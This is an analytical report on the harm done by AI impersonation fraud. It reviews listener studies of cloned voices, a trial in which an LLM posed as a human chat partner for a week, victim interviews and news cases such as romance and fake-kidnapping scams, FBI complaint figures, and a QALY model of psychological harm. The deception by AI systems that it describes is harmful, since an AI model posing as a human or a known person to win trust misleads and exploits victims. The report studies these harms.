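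Bhatti and colleagues describe their listeners' 37.5% accuracy as reliably worse than random guessing, which is misleading because they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who said "unsure" to a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would also score 37.5% on average. The published results for each clip imply that listeners were unsure in between 12% and 21% of their judgements. Excluding those judgements, accuracy was between 42% and 47%. That is still slightly below guessing, but with only 16 clips, a few misleading ones could easily account for it.

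Bhatti and colleagues wrote every "um" and "uh" into the scripts, so the AI voices said them too, and many listeners took these fillers and pauses as signs of a human speaker. Listeners also called some real speakers artificial for sounding flat or too polished. The nine of 22 listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity training did little better than the whole group, judging 6.4 of 16 clips correctly on average compared with 6.0.

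Other studies mostly fall between these two results. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners averaged 59% accuracy across familiar and unfamiliar voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones can sound as real as recordings of humans. But they had removed breaths and hesitations from both the clones and the human recordings, which may have made the humans sound less natural. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their judgements.

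People appear to have become more suspicious of voices without getting better at telling real from fake. ValidSoft, a company that sells software for detecting fake voices, quotes figures from a large study by Müller and Choong (2026). Between 2021 and 2026, accuracy on fake audio barely changed (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on real audio fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people distinguish the two, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, mostly because people called more real voices fake. If the same thing happens on the phone, some of the harm from voice cloning will fall on families who never hear a clone, for example when a grandmother doubts a grandson who really has had an accident.

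Voices could be easier or harder to judge on a live call than in recorded clips. Barrington and colleagues found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, and they suggest asking open-ended questions to keep a suspicious caller talking. But their listeners were concentrating on the voice and had nothing at stake. Someone who has just heard that a relative is in jail will probably pay more attention to the news than to the voice.

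### Voices the listener knows

Barrington's listeners had never met the speakers, so their results don't show whether Ruth would recognise a fake Tom. There is some evidence that knowing someone's voice helps. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then asked 47 of these people and 47 strangers to rate the clones and the original recordings. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. People who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or about the same, which suggests that they sometimes noticed something wrong. But they were rating voices at leisure, and people can dislike a clone slightly without realising that it is fake.

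Strong feelings about a speaker can also mislead people. The article *synthetic celebs fabricated family*, from the British security research centre CREST, describes a study that included clips of Donald Trump's voice. One listener thought the speaker was an idiot and concluded that it must really be Trump. A grandmother could make the same kind of mistake out of affection if a caller says something her grandson would say.

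The study closest to Ruth's situation is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from the first person's number. After interviewing both people, the researchers concluded that the cloned voice and spoofed number together were highly persuasive. Participants thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could see was for families and friends to agree on code words.

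The study was about what the experience was like and gives no success rate. Even if all seven people had done what the caller asked, the true rate in a wider population could have been as low as about 60%. It is also impossible to tell how much the voice persuaded people, because the familiar number was itself a good reason to believe the call. Each pair tested only one call. No experiment has kept up a cloned voice for weeks with someone who knows the real speaker, so it is unclear whether shared memories and family jokes would expose an impostor.

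### Harm that experiments have not measured

Experiments have shown that adults can mistake an LLM for a human over a week of texting, and that they often mistake a clone for the real speaker in a short clip. Researchers have learned very little from these experiments about how being deceived affects people, mainly because of ethical constraints.

The ethics board approved Gressel and colleagues' trial because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging. The researchers limited the trial to a week of platonic chat, screened volunteers for severe distress and asked for no money. Automatic alerts flagged worrying messages, and staff read the chats twice a day. Any volunteer who became seriously upset would have gone straight to counselling, but none did. However, the trial excluded what victims of romance fraud describe as most painful, so the lack of harm in it is hardly reassuring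 about six months with Daniel.

Most of this monitoring also took place before the volunteers learned the truth, whereas fraud victims often feel the worst distress after they find out. The questionnaire given after the reveal covered whether volunteers were surprised, whether knowing would have changed their answers, and what they had liked and disliked about the LLM, but not whether they felt shame, sadness or anger. One volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," which could express grief or amusement at a clever trick.

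Some of this would have been easy to measure. Before the volunteers knew about the deception, they had answered four questions about their trust in people generally. Asking the same questions a month later would have shown whether that trust had fallen, although with 22 people only a fairly large drop would have been detectable.

The trial could also have helped show whether it is worse to learn that a machine wrote the messages or that a person did. Both the human and the LLM had built trust under a pretext, following a scammer's playbook, but the researchers asked for detailed reactions only to the LLM. A larger study could give each volunteer one partner, either human or LLM, tell them the truth at the end and compare how the two groups felt over the following weeks. An ethics board might well allow that, since it adds little risk to the trial that one has already approved. Volunteers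 in both groups would be only mildly disappointed, though, and the answer might be different for someone who had planned to marry the partner.

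## What is known from real cases of AI impersonation

Victims of real AI impersonation have experienced deception that no ethics board would allow in an experiment, but researchers have interviewed very few of them. Most of what is known comes from news reports and complaints to the FBI, and both usually depend on the victim's belief that the deceiver used AI.

### The Michigan interviews

The most direct study of victims is a short conference paper from the University of Michigan, *Experiencing Deceptive AI* (Zhang, Xian and Schaub, 2025). The researchers recruited participants through social media, a university mailing list, personal contacts and the paid research platform Prolific. Of the 336 people who answered a screening survey, seven completed an interview. Some of the seven may not have been victims themselves, since the survey also asked about scams aimed at someone the respondent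 knew. Participants tended to be young and well educated, and nobody checked whether the audio or video they described was AI-made.

The seven people Zhang and colleagues interviewed reported anxiety, insomnia and lingering self-blame. Some had become reluctant to accept a voice or a video as proof of identity. The study doesn't report how many people had each reaction or how long it lasted, so it shows little more than that such reactions happen. Victims of human fraudsters describe the same reactions. The interviews didn't reveal any distress specific to AI impersonation, though a sample this small could easily miss it.

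Most participants had thought of deepfakes as entertainment, such as celebrity face swaps and political parodies, and weren't prepared for one that looked ordinary. They judged a message mainly by whether it seemed like something the person would send. If it did, they overlooked small flaws in the picture or sound. One participant heard from a supposed former classmate who had the right face and name and used the participant's nickname, "which made it feel personal".

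Zhang and colleagues conclude that people are most vulnerable when the deceiver poses as someone they know only moderately well, such as a distant relative or a coworker. One woman recognised a deepfake of her sister immediately because she had known her sister's mannerisms all her life. At the other extreme, few people would send money to somebody they barely know. The researchers call the relationships in between a "gray zone", where people know someone well enough to trust them but not well enough to notice odd behaviour.

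This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. One of the supporting quotations is only a participant's guess about how other people would react to a fake video of her acquaintance. The small experiment with cloned voices and spoofed phone numbers suggested that close relatives do get fooled. Knowing someone well probably helps a person who can watch a video calmly, but it may make a mother who hears her child crying easier to fool, because the news frightens her more. The gray zone may therefore describe requests for favours better than it describes emergencies.

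### Long deceptions in the news

The best-known victim is a French woman whom the press calls Anne. According to the TV channel TF1, which broadcast her story in January 2025, she believed for about a year and a half that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt, and paid scammers €830,000. They sent her faked pictures of the actor in a hospital bed, supposedly being treated for cancer. When she saw news that the real Pitt had a girlfriend, they sent her a fake news bulletin in which a presenter announced his relationship with "Anne". Press reports said she had been in hospital with severe depression.

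So many people mocked Anne online after the broadcast that TF1 withdrew the programme. Netflix's French account and the football club Toulouse joined in, and the club later apologised. Many jokes were about how crude the pictures looked. But Anne had received them over many months from someone she already trusted, while the public saw them all at once and knew they were fake. Her depression can't be attributed to the deception alone, because she had also lost a fortune and been ridiculed across the country.

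South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) quotes Maria, the Filipino domestic worker, as saying that the fake prince who deceived her kept messaging even while she slept, and that it felt like "a love spell that connected our minds". The evidence of AI in her case is unusually good, because Agence France-Presse journalists saw a recording of one of the video calls. Researchers have traced some scams that use the prince's likeness to crime syndicates in Nigeria.

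Another woman believed for a year that she was dating Jon Bon Jovi. She lost a lot of money and nearly lost her house, according to TechRadar's *‘She lost a lot of money. She almost lost her house’*.

An invented persona can be as convincing as an impersonated celebrity. ThreatCluster's *Retired Psychologist Scammed $180k in Deepfake Romance Fraud* describes how Michael, a retired psychologist in Queensland, lost $180,000 after meeting "Melanie", supposedly a nurse in South Africa, on a dating app. The scammers used stolen pictures and a cloned voice, and when Michael became suspicious, they regained his trust with fake documents. His training evidently didn't protect him, although one case can't show whether psychologists are harder to deceive than other people. The summary doesn't give the length of the relationship or its effect on his health.

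A man called "Bryan" charmed Maggie Ayres, a widow in Perth, through messages and scheduled video calls, then borrowed tens of thousands of dollars from her for repairs to oil rig equipment. In Seniors Discount Club's *Sophisticated digital deception hits widow*, she says she lost "my companion, but also my independence, my self-confidence and my value". She has also described herself as totally dependent on her children. She lists the companion first, which fits the "double hit" that Whitty and Buchanan found among victims who had never encountered a deepfake.

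News reports overrepresent large losses and famous names, because a story about a fake Brad Pitt attracts more readers than one about an invented stranger who borrowed $900. Journalists also rely on the victim or a relative to describe the distress, and don't measure symptoms. Their reports can therefore show how AI impersonation works on particular people, but not what it does to the average victim.

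### What AI contributed to these cases

AI's most visible role was in helping deceivers overcome their victims' doubts. "Donnie" cancelled his promised video call with Jean Booth, but Context's *Deep love or deepfake?* reports that the man who deceived Beth Hyland, a 53-year-old administrative assistant in Michigan, used a deepfaked face on Skype calls. Within months she had taken out $26,000 in loans for him.

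The clearest example is Abigail, a woman in Los Angeles who lost $81,000 and her condo to someone posing as the soap opera actor Steve Burton. In Fox News' *LA woman scammed out of $81K and condo by fake celebrity impersonator*, her daughter Vivian describes threatening to go to the police. Abigail then showed her a video, meant to prove the relationship, in which Burton seemed to address Abigail by name and called her his queen. Vivian said immediately that it was AI, but the video had convinced her mother, who argued back, pointing to the face, the voice and her phone calls with him.

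Video also exposed some of the scammers. Michael discovered the fraud when he noticed small visual discrepancies during a call, and a glitch made Ayres question what she was seeing. *'Boyfriend' Was a Deepfake Romance Scam* (2024) reports that a detail in a video raised suspicion two years into an Australian woman's online relationship. The scammers had used manipulated footage to impersonate a real news anchor.

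Someone deceived by a flawless deepfake may still be talking to it, unaware that there is anything to tell a journalist, so these endings do not show that people usually notice deepfakes. As the software improves, fewer relationships are likely to end because of a glitch.

It is often unclear whether a case involved AI. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes one such case in its podcast. Diane was still mourning her boyfriend when a man claiming to be Keanu Reeves contacted her through the game Words With Friends. She had doubts at first, but a video chat and voice messages convinced her, and over three years he took more than $160,000 from her. He may have used a deepfake, but a scammer can also play old footage of an actor over a bad connection.

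Court cases can provide better evidence. Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026) reports that three people have admitted taking part in a romance fraud that used dating apps to find victims and AI-driven video. The victims were in 25 US states, Germany and Austria. This confirms that criminals have used the technique on many people, but guilty pleas aren't evidence of how those people felt afterwards.

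Nearly all the AI content reported in these cases is a face or a voice, probably because victims and reporters can see or hear it, whereas a message from an LLM looks like any other. If scam workers use chatbots as routinely as insiders told Gressel and colleagues, many of the victims were probably also reading machine-written text. None of them is on record describing what it was like to learn that software wrote the messages, and such reactions are almost entirely undocumented.

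### A single call, for comparison

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a very different kind of impersonation. One morning in May, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter having a panic attack and apologising. The man asked whether Del Mastro was alone, told her not to speak and ordered her to leave the house.

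For five hours Del Mastro followed the man's instructions, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He finally sent her to a grocery store where he had promised to release her daughter. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

Del Mastro's ordeal was probably more terrifying than any five hours of Anne's relationship with "Brad Pitt". But when it ended, her daughter was safe and she had no false relationship to mourn, whereas Anne had to give up someone she had loved for more than a year. A fake kidnapping may be more likely to cause post-traumatic symptoms because it appears to threaten someone's life, while a long fake romance seems more likely to cause grief and lasting doubt about one's own judgement. No study has compared the two directly.

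The deceivers also had to isolate their victims in different ways. The kidnapper needed to stop Del Mastro from phoning one person for a few hours, so he kept her busy and frightened. Someone running a long romance has to keep the victim deceived through many evenings when she could talk to a friend. When Vivian asked her mother, Abigail, what was going on, Abigail was already protecting the relationship herself and told Vivian it was none of her business.

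### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025, recording 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million. The table compares them with all complaints.

| Type of complaint | All complaints | AI-related | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every type | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
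| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 (3.5%) | $28 million | $1.4 million (5.2%) |
| Any type, from people aged 60 and over | 201,266 | 3,143 (1.6%) | $7.7 billion | $352 million (4.5%) |

People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Someone who has stopped working may never make up a loss that large.

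The 626 confidence and romance complaints are the closest available official count of sustained AI impersonation, but the count is poor. It includes calls in a relative's cloned voice, which accounted for more than $5 million of the $19 million lost. It excludes romance-baiting complaints that IC3 classed as investment fraud. The breakdown by type also covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so the rest could include more romance scams.

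Complaints are labeled as AI-related only if they mention AI, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, so victims who never suspected AI aren't counted as AI cases. This could explain why confidence and romance victims who mentioned AI lost about $30,000 on average, compared with about $40,000 for all victims of that type. People who notice the AI may get out of the scam sooner. The difference could also come from a few very large losses among victims who didn't mention AI.

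Some victims also wrongly blame AI. They may have heard about deepfakes on the news, and it is less embarrassing to have been fooled by advanced technology than by a man with a stolen photo. These mistakes would inflate the count of AI impersonation cases, though probably by less than cases where victims don't notice the AI reduce it.

Most victims never complain, but a survey can still count them. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimates that scammers took money from 15 million American adults in 2025. About 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. If each victim experienced one scam, that would be roughly 1.8 million people, or 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. Like the FBI count, this figure depends on victims recognising AI, so it misses some AI scams and wrongly includes others that didn't use AI.

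The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct the FBI's figures. It puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied the same multiplier to both. This allows for victims who don't report, but not for those who report a fraud without realising it involved AI.

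None of these totals says how much people suffered, and a victim who paid nothing adds nothing to the losses.

### People whose faces and voices scammers use

There is hardly any research on the people impersonated. Gelineau (2026) notes in *What to know about the innocent people romance scammers use as bait* that much less is known about them than about the people who lose money.

She also reported for the Associated Press and Frontline on Hunter Bigham, the sales executive in Mississippi whose pictures scammers have used for more than eight years. The scammers built their profiles from stolen photographs, and nothing suggests that they needed AI at first. The Associated Press found 177 Facebook accounts under one false name, Henry Clerk or Clark, that used Bigham's photos as profile pictures. Victims who contacted him had lost about $1.4 million in total.

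Some of those victims think Bigham is the scammer. They have threatened to hurt him, his family and themselves, and one said he knew where Bigham lived and vowed to destroy his son's career. According to Frontline, the threats have left Bigham with a constant sense of dread. Internet platforms have rejected most of his requests to remove the fake profiles, and his complaints to the FBI have not helped.

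People have suggested that Bigham remove himself from the internet. He is a gay man who struggled with shame for years before he could live openly, and the advice upsets him because it would mean hiding again. "It nearly killed me," he says of the struggle. The shame has also returned now that criminals use his image to cheat vulnerable people, and he feels something close to guilt even though he took no part in the deception.

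Scammers can cause this kind of harm for many years with photographs alone. Scott Cole, who has spent his career teaching fitness and stretching, told Good Morning America that scammers have used his pictures since around 2010. He found it painful that they used his likeness to do "something really awful" when his own work was about helping people.

AI lets a deceiver make a person's likeness move and speak. Dr Maurice Sholas told AARP's podcast that he was stunned when a friend sent him a TikTok video in which his likeness promoted vitamins. He had never recorded it. The fake advertisement did not involve a sustained relationship with one person, but it could damage a doctor's standing with patients who believe he recommended the product.

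Steve Burton receives roughly a thousand messages a day, and about 100 come from people who think they are already talking to him on another app, according to ArcaMax. He told ABC that he knows of hundreds of fans who have lost money. Some come to his public appearances and look at him as though they had been in a relationship for years, and he has to tell them he doesn't know them. "It's so sad, you see the devastation," he says in Moorhouse's account. Burton can warn people through an account with many followers, but someone who isn't famous has no comparable way to reach strangers who have fallen for a copy of them.

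In a Massachusetts stalking case, James Florence harassed a university professor for years and programmed chatbots to impersonate her, according to the US Justice Department. He gave the chatbots personal details, including her home address, and they had sexual conversations with users and invited them to her house. He agreed in early 2025 to plead guilty to cyberstalking. Users of such sites generally know they are talking to software, but the chatbots could still put her in danger if a user believed the address was hers.

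The professor had more reason to fear for her safety than anyone else in this section. The chatbots could hold many conversations while her stalker was asleep. Her case probably isn't typical of AI-related harassment, but FBI figures suggest such harassment is not rare. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more AI-related complaints about harassment and stalking than about confidence and romance fraud, although it doesn't say how many involved impersonation.

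Copying someone's voice without permission takes little effort or audio. Arshad cites a 2025 Consumer Reports test in which researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with four of six voice-cloning products. Those four checked for consent only by asking the user to tick a box. Bigham's scammers relied on a large supply of attractive photographs, but a voice clone can be made from a few seconds of speech, so people who post much less about themselves are now also exposed.

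### When people who know each other stop trusting each other

In the Michigan study, one participant saw a suspicious video that seemed to show her friend. The friend said it was a deepfake, but the participant didn't believe her, and the friendship ended. If the friend was telling the truth, both lost someone close to them over something the friend had never done, and the participant had no one she would believe to tell her the video was fake.

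A denial does little to settle such a dispute, because someone who really had appeared in the video might also call it a deepfake. Much depends on what the viewer already believes. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that her friend would do what the video shows and a 0.1% chance that anyone would fake it, she should consider the video about 50 times more likely to be real than fake. If she thought the chance of a fake was also 5%, real and fake would be about equally likely. People who know deepfakes mainly as comedy are probably closer to the 0.1% estimate, which makes it hard for an honest friend to clear her name. Greater awareness of deepfakes would help her, but it would also help people who dismiss genuine videos as fake.

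Victims can also turn against relatives whom nobody has impersonated. Abigail trusted the video over Vivian. Anne's daughter spent more than a year trying to persuade her mother that she wasn't talking to Brad Pitt. In both cases the impostor was offering affection, and the relative was threatening something the victim valued.

*The Fraud Nobody Counts* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells a severe psychiatric case reported by clinicians at Baylor College of Medicine, though the deceiver seems to have been an ordinary human fraudster. A 30-year-old woman with schizophrenia had for years paid a medium who claimed to speak for her dead boyfriend. When her family persuaded her to cut contact, she felt betrayed by them, and within weeks she was hospitalized with acute psychosis. The timing doesn't prove that ending contact caused the relapse, since worsening illness could also have deepened the conflict.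 But the case suggests that some people need psychiatric support when relatives break up a deception. An AI medium with the boyfriend's cloned voice would be even harder to give up.

People can also make the opposite mistake and doubt someone genuine. Participants in Michigan had become wary of voice and video in general, and listeners in experiments now call more real voices fake than they did a few years ago. This distrust could leave the real Tom without help if he ever has to ring Ruth from a borrowed phone. Most of the people in these cases were too trusting, and fraud statistics don't include anyone who wrongly ignores a real call for help.

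Families may also have to deal with guilt on both sides. Vivian was never deceived by the video, yet in Moorhouse's account she still blames herself and asks why she hadn't seen what was happening. Abigail had hidden the relationship from her, so she had little chance of noticing it. A daughter in that position has to forgive her mother for believing a stranger over her, while wondering whether she should have noticed that her mother was lonely.

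## How large the psychological harm could be

Nobody has estimated the total psychological harm from AI impersonation. Two British methods estimate the distress caused by fraud of all kinds, but their results for the same year differ by a factor of about seven. The method with the lower estimate also provides most of the components for a rough model of the harm from sustained impersonation.

### Lost life satisfaction

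The consumer organisation Which? published the higher estimate in 2021 in *Scams and Subjective Wellbeing*. The paper uses the Crime Survey for England and Wales, whose interviewers ask people about crimes they experienced in the past year. A random subset of respondents also rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Which? combined three years of survey data covering 17,186 people, including 1,094 fraud victims.

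The calculation has three steps:

1. Find out how much extra income it takes to raise life satisfaction. Which? used an earlier experiment in which a full point was worth roughly £16,000.
2. Compare fraud victims with people who had experienced no crime, allowing for age, education and other things that affect satisfaction. The victims scored 0.17 points lower.
3. Work out how much extra income would make up for that difference. The answer was £2,509 per victim.

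The consumer group Which? estimated the harm to victims' wellbeing at about £2,500 per fraud. It multiplied this by the 3.7 million frauds in 2019–20 to get a total of £9.3 billion. In frauds where the victim lost money, the average financial loss was about £600.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of £438 to £4,732 per victim, or £1.6 billion to £17.5 billion in total. The total also multiplies a figure per victim by the number of incidents, so someone defrauded twice in a year counts twice. The survey measured people only once, so some victims may already have been less satisfied with their lives before the fraud. Which? replies that victims felt their activities were about as worthwhile as other people did, and that people who were already unhappy should have scored lower on that too. This is weak reassurance, because a lonely person who values her job could be dissatisfied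 with her life and also more open to a stranger's messages.

The average combines two groups of victims with very different scores. Those with no lasting financial loss scored only 0.09 points below non-victims, which could be chance. Those who didn't get their money back scored another 0.49 points lower. Their total gap from non-victims was nearly 0.6 points, about the same as the 0.57 that Which? found for violent crime. Ruth, whose $84,000 is gone, would belong to this second group.

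Which? concludes that financial loss causes most of the harm. That is probably right for its sample, two thirds of whom had experienced bank or credit account fraud, where the thief may never speak to the victim. The conclusion is much weaker evidence about romance fraud, which the survey groups with lottery and inheritance scams.

### Quality-adjusted life years

A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is one year of life in full health. Someone who lives for a year at 80% of full health loses 0.2 QALYs, and so does someone who lives for two years at 90%. Researchers can use the unit to add up the health lost to illnesses that differ in severity and length.

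Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, use QALYs to value emotional harm for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. For each kind of harm they multiply four numbers:

share of victims affected × loss of quality of life × duration in years × £70,000

The £70,000 is the Treasury's value for one QALY. For fraud, the calculation looks like this:

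| Harm | Share of fraud victims | Loss of quality of life | Duration | Cost per person affected | Average over all fraud victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 7% | 3.0% | 1.25 years | £2,620 | £183 |
| Depression | 4% | 14.5% | 0.167 years | £1,700 | £68 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 8% | 13.3% | 0.167 years | £1,550 | £124 |

The last column adds up to £375, not the published £360, probably because the percentages were rounded. Fear makes up almost half of the total, despite being the mildest harm, because it lasts more than seven times as long as the others.

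In this calculation, Haslam and colleagues assume that depression and anxiety last only two months after any non-violent crime, a duration they took from a 2007 paper. The assumed duration is therefore the same for a six-month romance fraud as for a car theft. For violent crime, they assume that depression lasts one year and anxiety three. If those durations applied to fraud and the same shares of victims had each condition, the average for fraud would rise from £375 to about £2,790.

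Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, applied the method to more recent data and estimated the harm at £613 per incident, or £1.9 billion in total. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) directs analysts to this newer edition for fraud. The newer estimate still counts only fear, depression and anxiety, and Cornwell and Watkins say this probably underestimates the harm. Shame, grief and lost trust are counted only if they cause one of those three.

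This narrow count helps explain why Which? got a figure about seven times the Home Office's for 2019–20. Which? based its figure on life satisfaction, which reflects anything that makes a victim's life worse, including money trouble, and may also reflect unhappiness that began before the fraud. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, since the bottom of the Which? range (£438) is close to the Home Office's £360.

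### A model for 1,000 victims

The calculation below is an illustration, not a measurement. It estimates the QALYs lost by 1,000 victims of sustained impersonation:

victims × extra share who become ill because of the deception × loss of quality of life × duration in years

None of the inputs comes from victims of AI, and most come from frauds without a false identity.

The low value for the extra share who become ill is 8%, the share of all fraud victims with anxiety in the Home Office's figures. The middle value, 10.8%, comes from Madrid, where Sarriá and colleagues found that difference in the rate of probable mental disorder between the worst-hit fraud victims and people who reported no fraud. Some of the difference may have existed before the fraud.

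The high value, 27%, comes from *Victims of Fraud* by Ganzini, McFarland and Bloom, one of the 1990 papers on the Oregon pyramid scheme. The scheme's organiser was a retired manager from the electronics firm where most of the investors had worked, so many of them had reason to trust him. The researchers gave psychiatric interviews to 77 victims and to 66 people matched for age, sex and area. In the 20 months after the loss, 29% of the victims had an episode of major depression, compared with 2% of the comparison group. Reverse causation is unlikely, because people with a history of mental disorder were no more likely to have fallen for the scheme. But the sample was small, and nearly half of the victims had lost more than $40,000 at 1985 prices.

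The result of a recent English survey falls between the middle and high values. For *Invisible Harms*, Skidmore, Halkon and colleagues (2026) invited 3,424 fraud victims who had been in contact with two police forces. Of the 311 who took part, 17.9% said the fraud had made them depressed. If it had made none of the others depressed, the rate among all 3,424 would be 1.6%, though some of the worst affected may also have been unwilling to answer.

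Give Hour's *How Much Did You Lose?* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a Gallup survey, in which 73% of American scam victims said the experience had hurt their mental health. That group could include people who felt low for a week, so 73% isn't a reliable estimate of the share who become ill.

The low and middle severity values are the Home Office's weights for moderate anxiety (13.3%) and mild depression (14.5%). The high value, 39.6%, is the weight for moderate depression in the 2015 update of the Global Burden of Disease weights, which the Home Office also uses.

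The low value for duration is the Home Office's two months. The middle value comes from Oregon, where 48% of those who had become depressed still had symptoms six months after the loss. If they kept recovering at that pace, the average duration would be about eight months (0.7 years). The high value is the three years that the Home Office assumes for anxiety after violent crime.

| | Low | Middle | High | QALYs lost if only this input changes from its middle value |
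|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share who become ill | 8% | 10.8% | 27% | 8 to 27 |
| Loss of quality of life | 13.3% | 14.5% | 39.6% | 10 to 30 |
| Duration in years | 0.167 | 0.7 | 3 | 3 to 47 |
| **QALYs lost by 1,000 victims** | **1.8** | **11** | **321** | |
| Value at £70,000 per QALY | £124,000 | £767,000 | £22.5 million | |

In the middle case, for example, 1,000 × 0.108 × 0.145 × 0.7 gives 11 QALYs.

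Duration affects the result most. Moving it from its low to its high value multiplies the total by 18, while doing the same with either of the other two inputs multiplies it by about three. Following a few hundred victims for several years would therefore probably improve the estimate more than another large survey of how many feel depressed.

The high case is almost certainly too high. It comes to about £22,500 per victim, close to the £26,340 the Home Office assigns to the physical and emotional harm of rape. It also assumes that everyone who becomes ill stays ill for three years, but about half of the depressed victims in Oregon had no depressive symptoms after six months. With the eight-month duration, the high case falls to 75 QALYs.

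The middle case is probably too low. At £767 per victim, it is only a little above the official figure of £613 for an average fraud, and most frauds involve no relationship. A figure between 11 and 75 QALYs seems more plausible than either extreme, though this judgement is based on evidence from other kinds of fraud.

The model also leaves out suicide, which could matter more than anything in the table. If one victim in 1,000 died by suicide with 15 healthy years ahead of her, that death alone would mean a loss of 15 QALYs, more than the total loss in the middle case. Police staff told Skidmore and colleagues about local fraud victims who had taken their own lives, including one who died during the research, but there is no reliable suicide rate to use in the model. The model also excludes harm to relatives and to the people impersonated.

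### Three ways AI could change the total

AI could increase the number of victims, make each deception last longer or involve a closer relationship, or make a deception of the same length and closeness hurt more. These changes multiply, so if each change raised harm by 50%, the total would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). The figures below apply invented multipliers to the middle case.

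| Scenario | Victims | Effect of length and closeness | Harm for the same deception | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | × 1 | × 1 | 11 |
| AI replaces human deceivers and nothing else changes | 1,000 | × 1 | × 1 | 11 |
| Twice as many victims | 2,000 | × 1 | × 1 | 22 |
| Twice as many victims, but shallower relationships | 2,000 | × 0.5 | × 1 | 11 |
| All three rise by half | 1,500 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | 37 |
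| Victims blame themselves less | 1,000 | × 1 | × 0.7 | 8 |

The evidence is strongest for an increase in victims, but it is indirect. The UK's National Assessment Centre reports that criminals are using generative AI more and finding ways to make fraud easier to commit. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that frauds other than bank and credit account fraud rose from 910,000 in the year to March 2017 to 1.7 million in the year to March 2025. That rise began years before chatbots could sustain a romance, and the ONS doesn't attribute it to AI.

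According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the ONS counted 4.2 million frauds in the year to September 2025, with no significant change from the year before, even though scam compounds were using chatbots daily by then. But the total could easily hide a rise in sustained impersonation. The National Assessment Centre lists romance fraud among the four most harmful types, which together make up a small proportion of all frauds. Romance fraud could therefore double without visibly changing the total.

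There is less evidence that AI makes deceptions last longer or involve closer relationships. In the week-long trial described earlier, volunteers trusted an LLM more than a human partner. Several studies reviewed by Bai and colleagues found worse effects after repeated or prolonged fraud. Nobody has shown that AI has made real deceptions longer. It could even make them shorter, since a deceiver who wins trust faster can ask for money sooner.

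No study has compared the victims of AI and human deceivers, so there is no direct evidence on whether the same deception does more harm when the deceiver is an AI rather than a human.

### Why the harm per victim might be larger

Cloning a loved one's voice could make the real voice an unavoidable reminder of the deception. Ruth can delete Daniel's photographs, but she will want to keep talking to Tom. If his voice reminds her of the call about the cyclist, an ordinary chat with him might make her anxious. In the Home Office's calculation, even mild fear is costly because it lasts more than a year, so a small rise in the number of people who stay afraid would matter.

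Constant attention, which an LLM can give more easily than a human deceiver, could also make the loss worse. A victim who spends more of her day with the persona may see less of the people who could comfort her later. The attention would also make her relationship with the persona closer, so a harm estimate that already includes closeness would double-count this effect if it added extra harm for constant attention.

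Victims may also feel that no form of communication is safe. After an ordinary text scam, Ruth could decide to trust only people she had seen on video. That rule won't reassure her if she knows that faces and voices can be faked. Among the victims Skidmore and colleagues surveyed, 51.6% worried about being victimised again and 43.6% had become distrustful of others. Some withdrew from online life altogether. AI could make such fears more common, and more reasonable, by letting the same criminals return with a new face.

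### Why it might be smaller

Victims may blame themselves less once everyone knows that fakes are convincing. Skidmore and colleagues found that self-blame was one of the strongest themes in victims' accounts and that it worsened the effects on their health. One victim had dreaded hearing from a support worker, but found it helpful to be told that fraudsters are professionals and that anyone might have reacted the same way.

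Being able to blame the technology would help most in a short case of mistaken identity. In a long deception, victims also blame themselves for what they agreed to do, which better technology doesn't excuse. Another victim told the researchers, "I was so obedient. That's what I hate." Publicity about deepfakes could also make people less forgiving, because they may think the victim should have known. The public was unforgiving toward Anne, the French woman who believed she was dating Brad Pitt.

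Quicker detection would reduce the harm more reliably. If a bank or a dating platform ended a false romance in its second week, the victim would have less to mourn and would probably have lost less money. But criminals can use AI to avoid detection, and it is unclear whether AI will help them more than it helps the banks and platforms.

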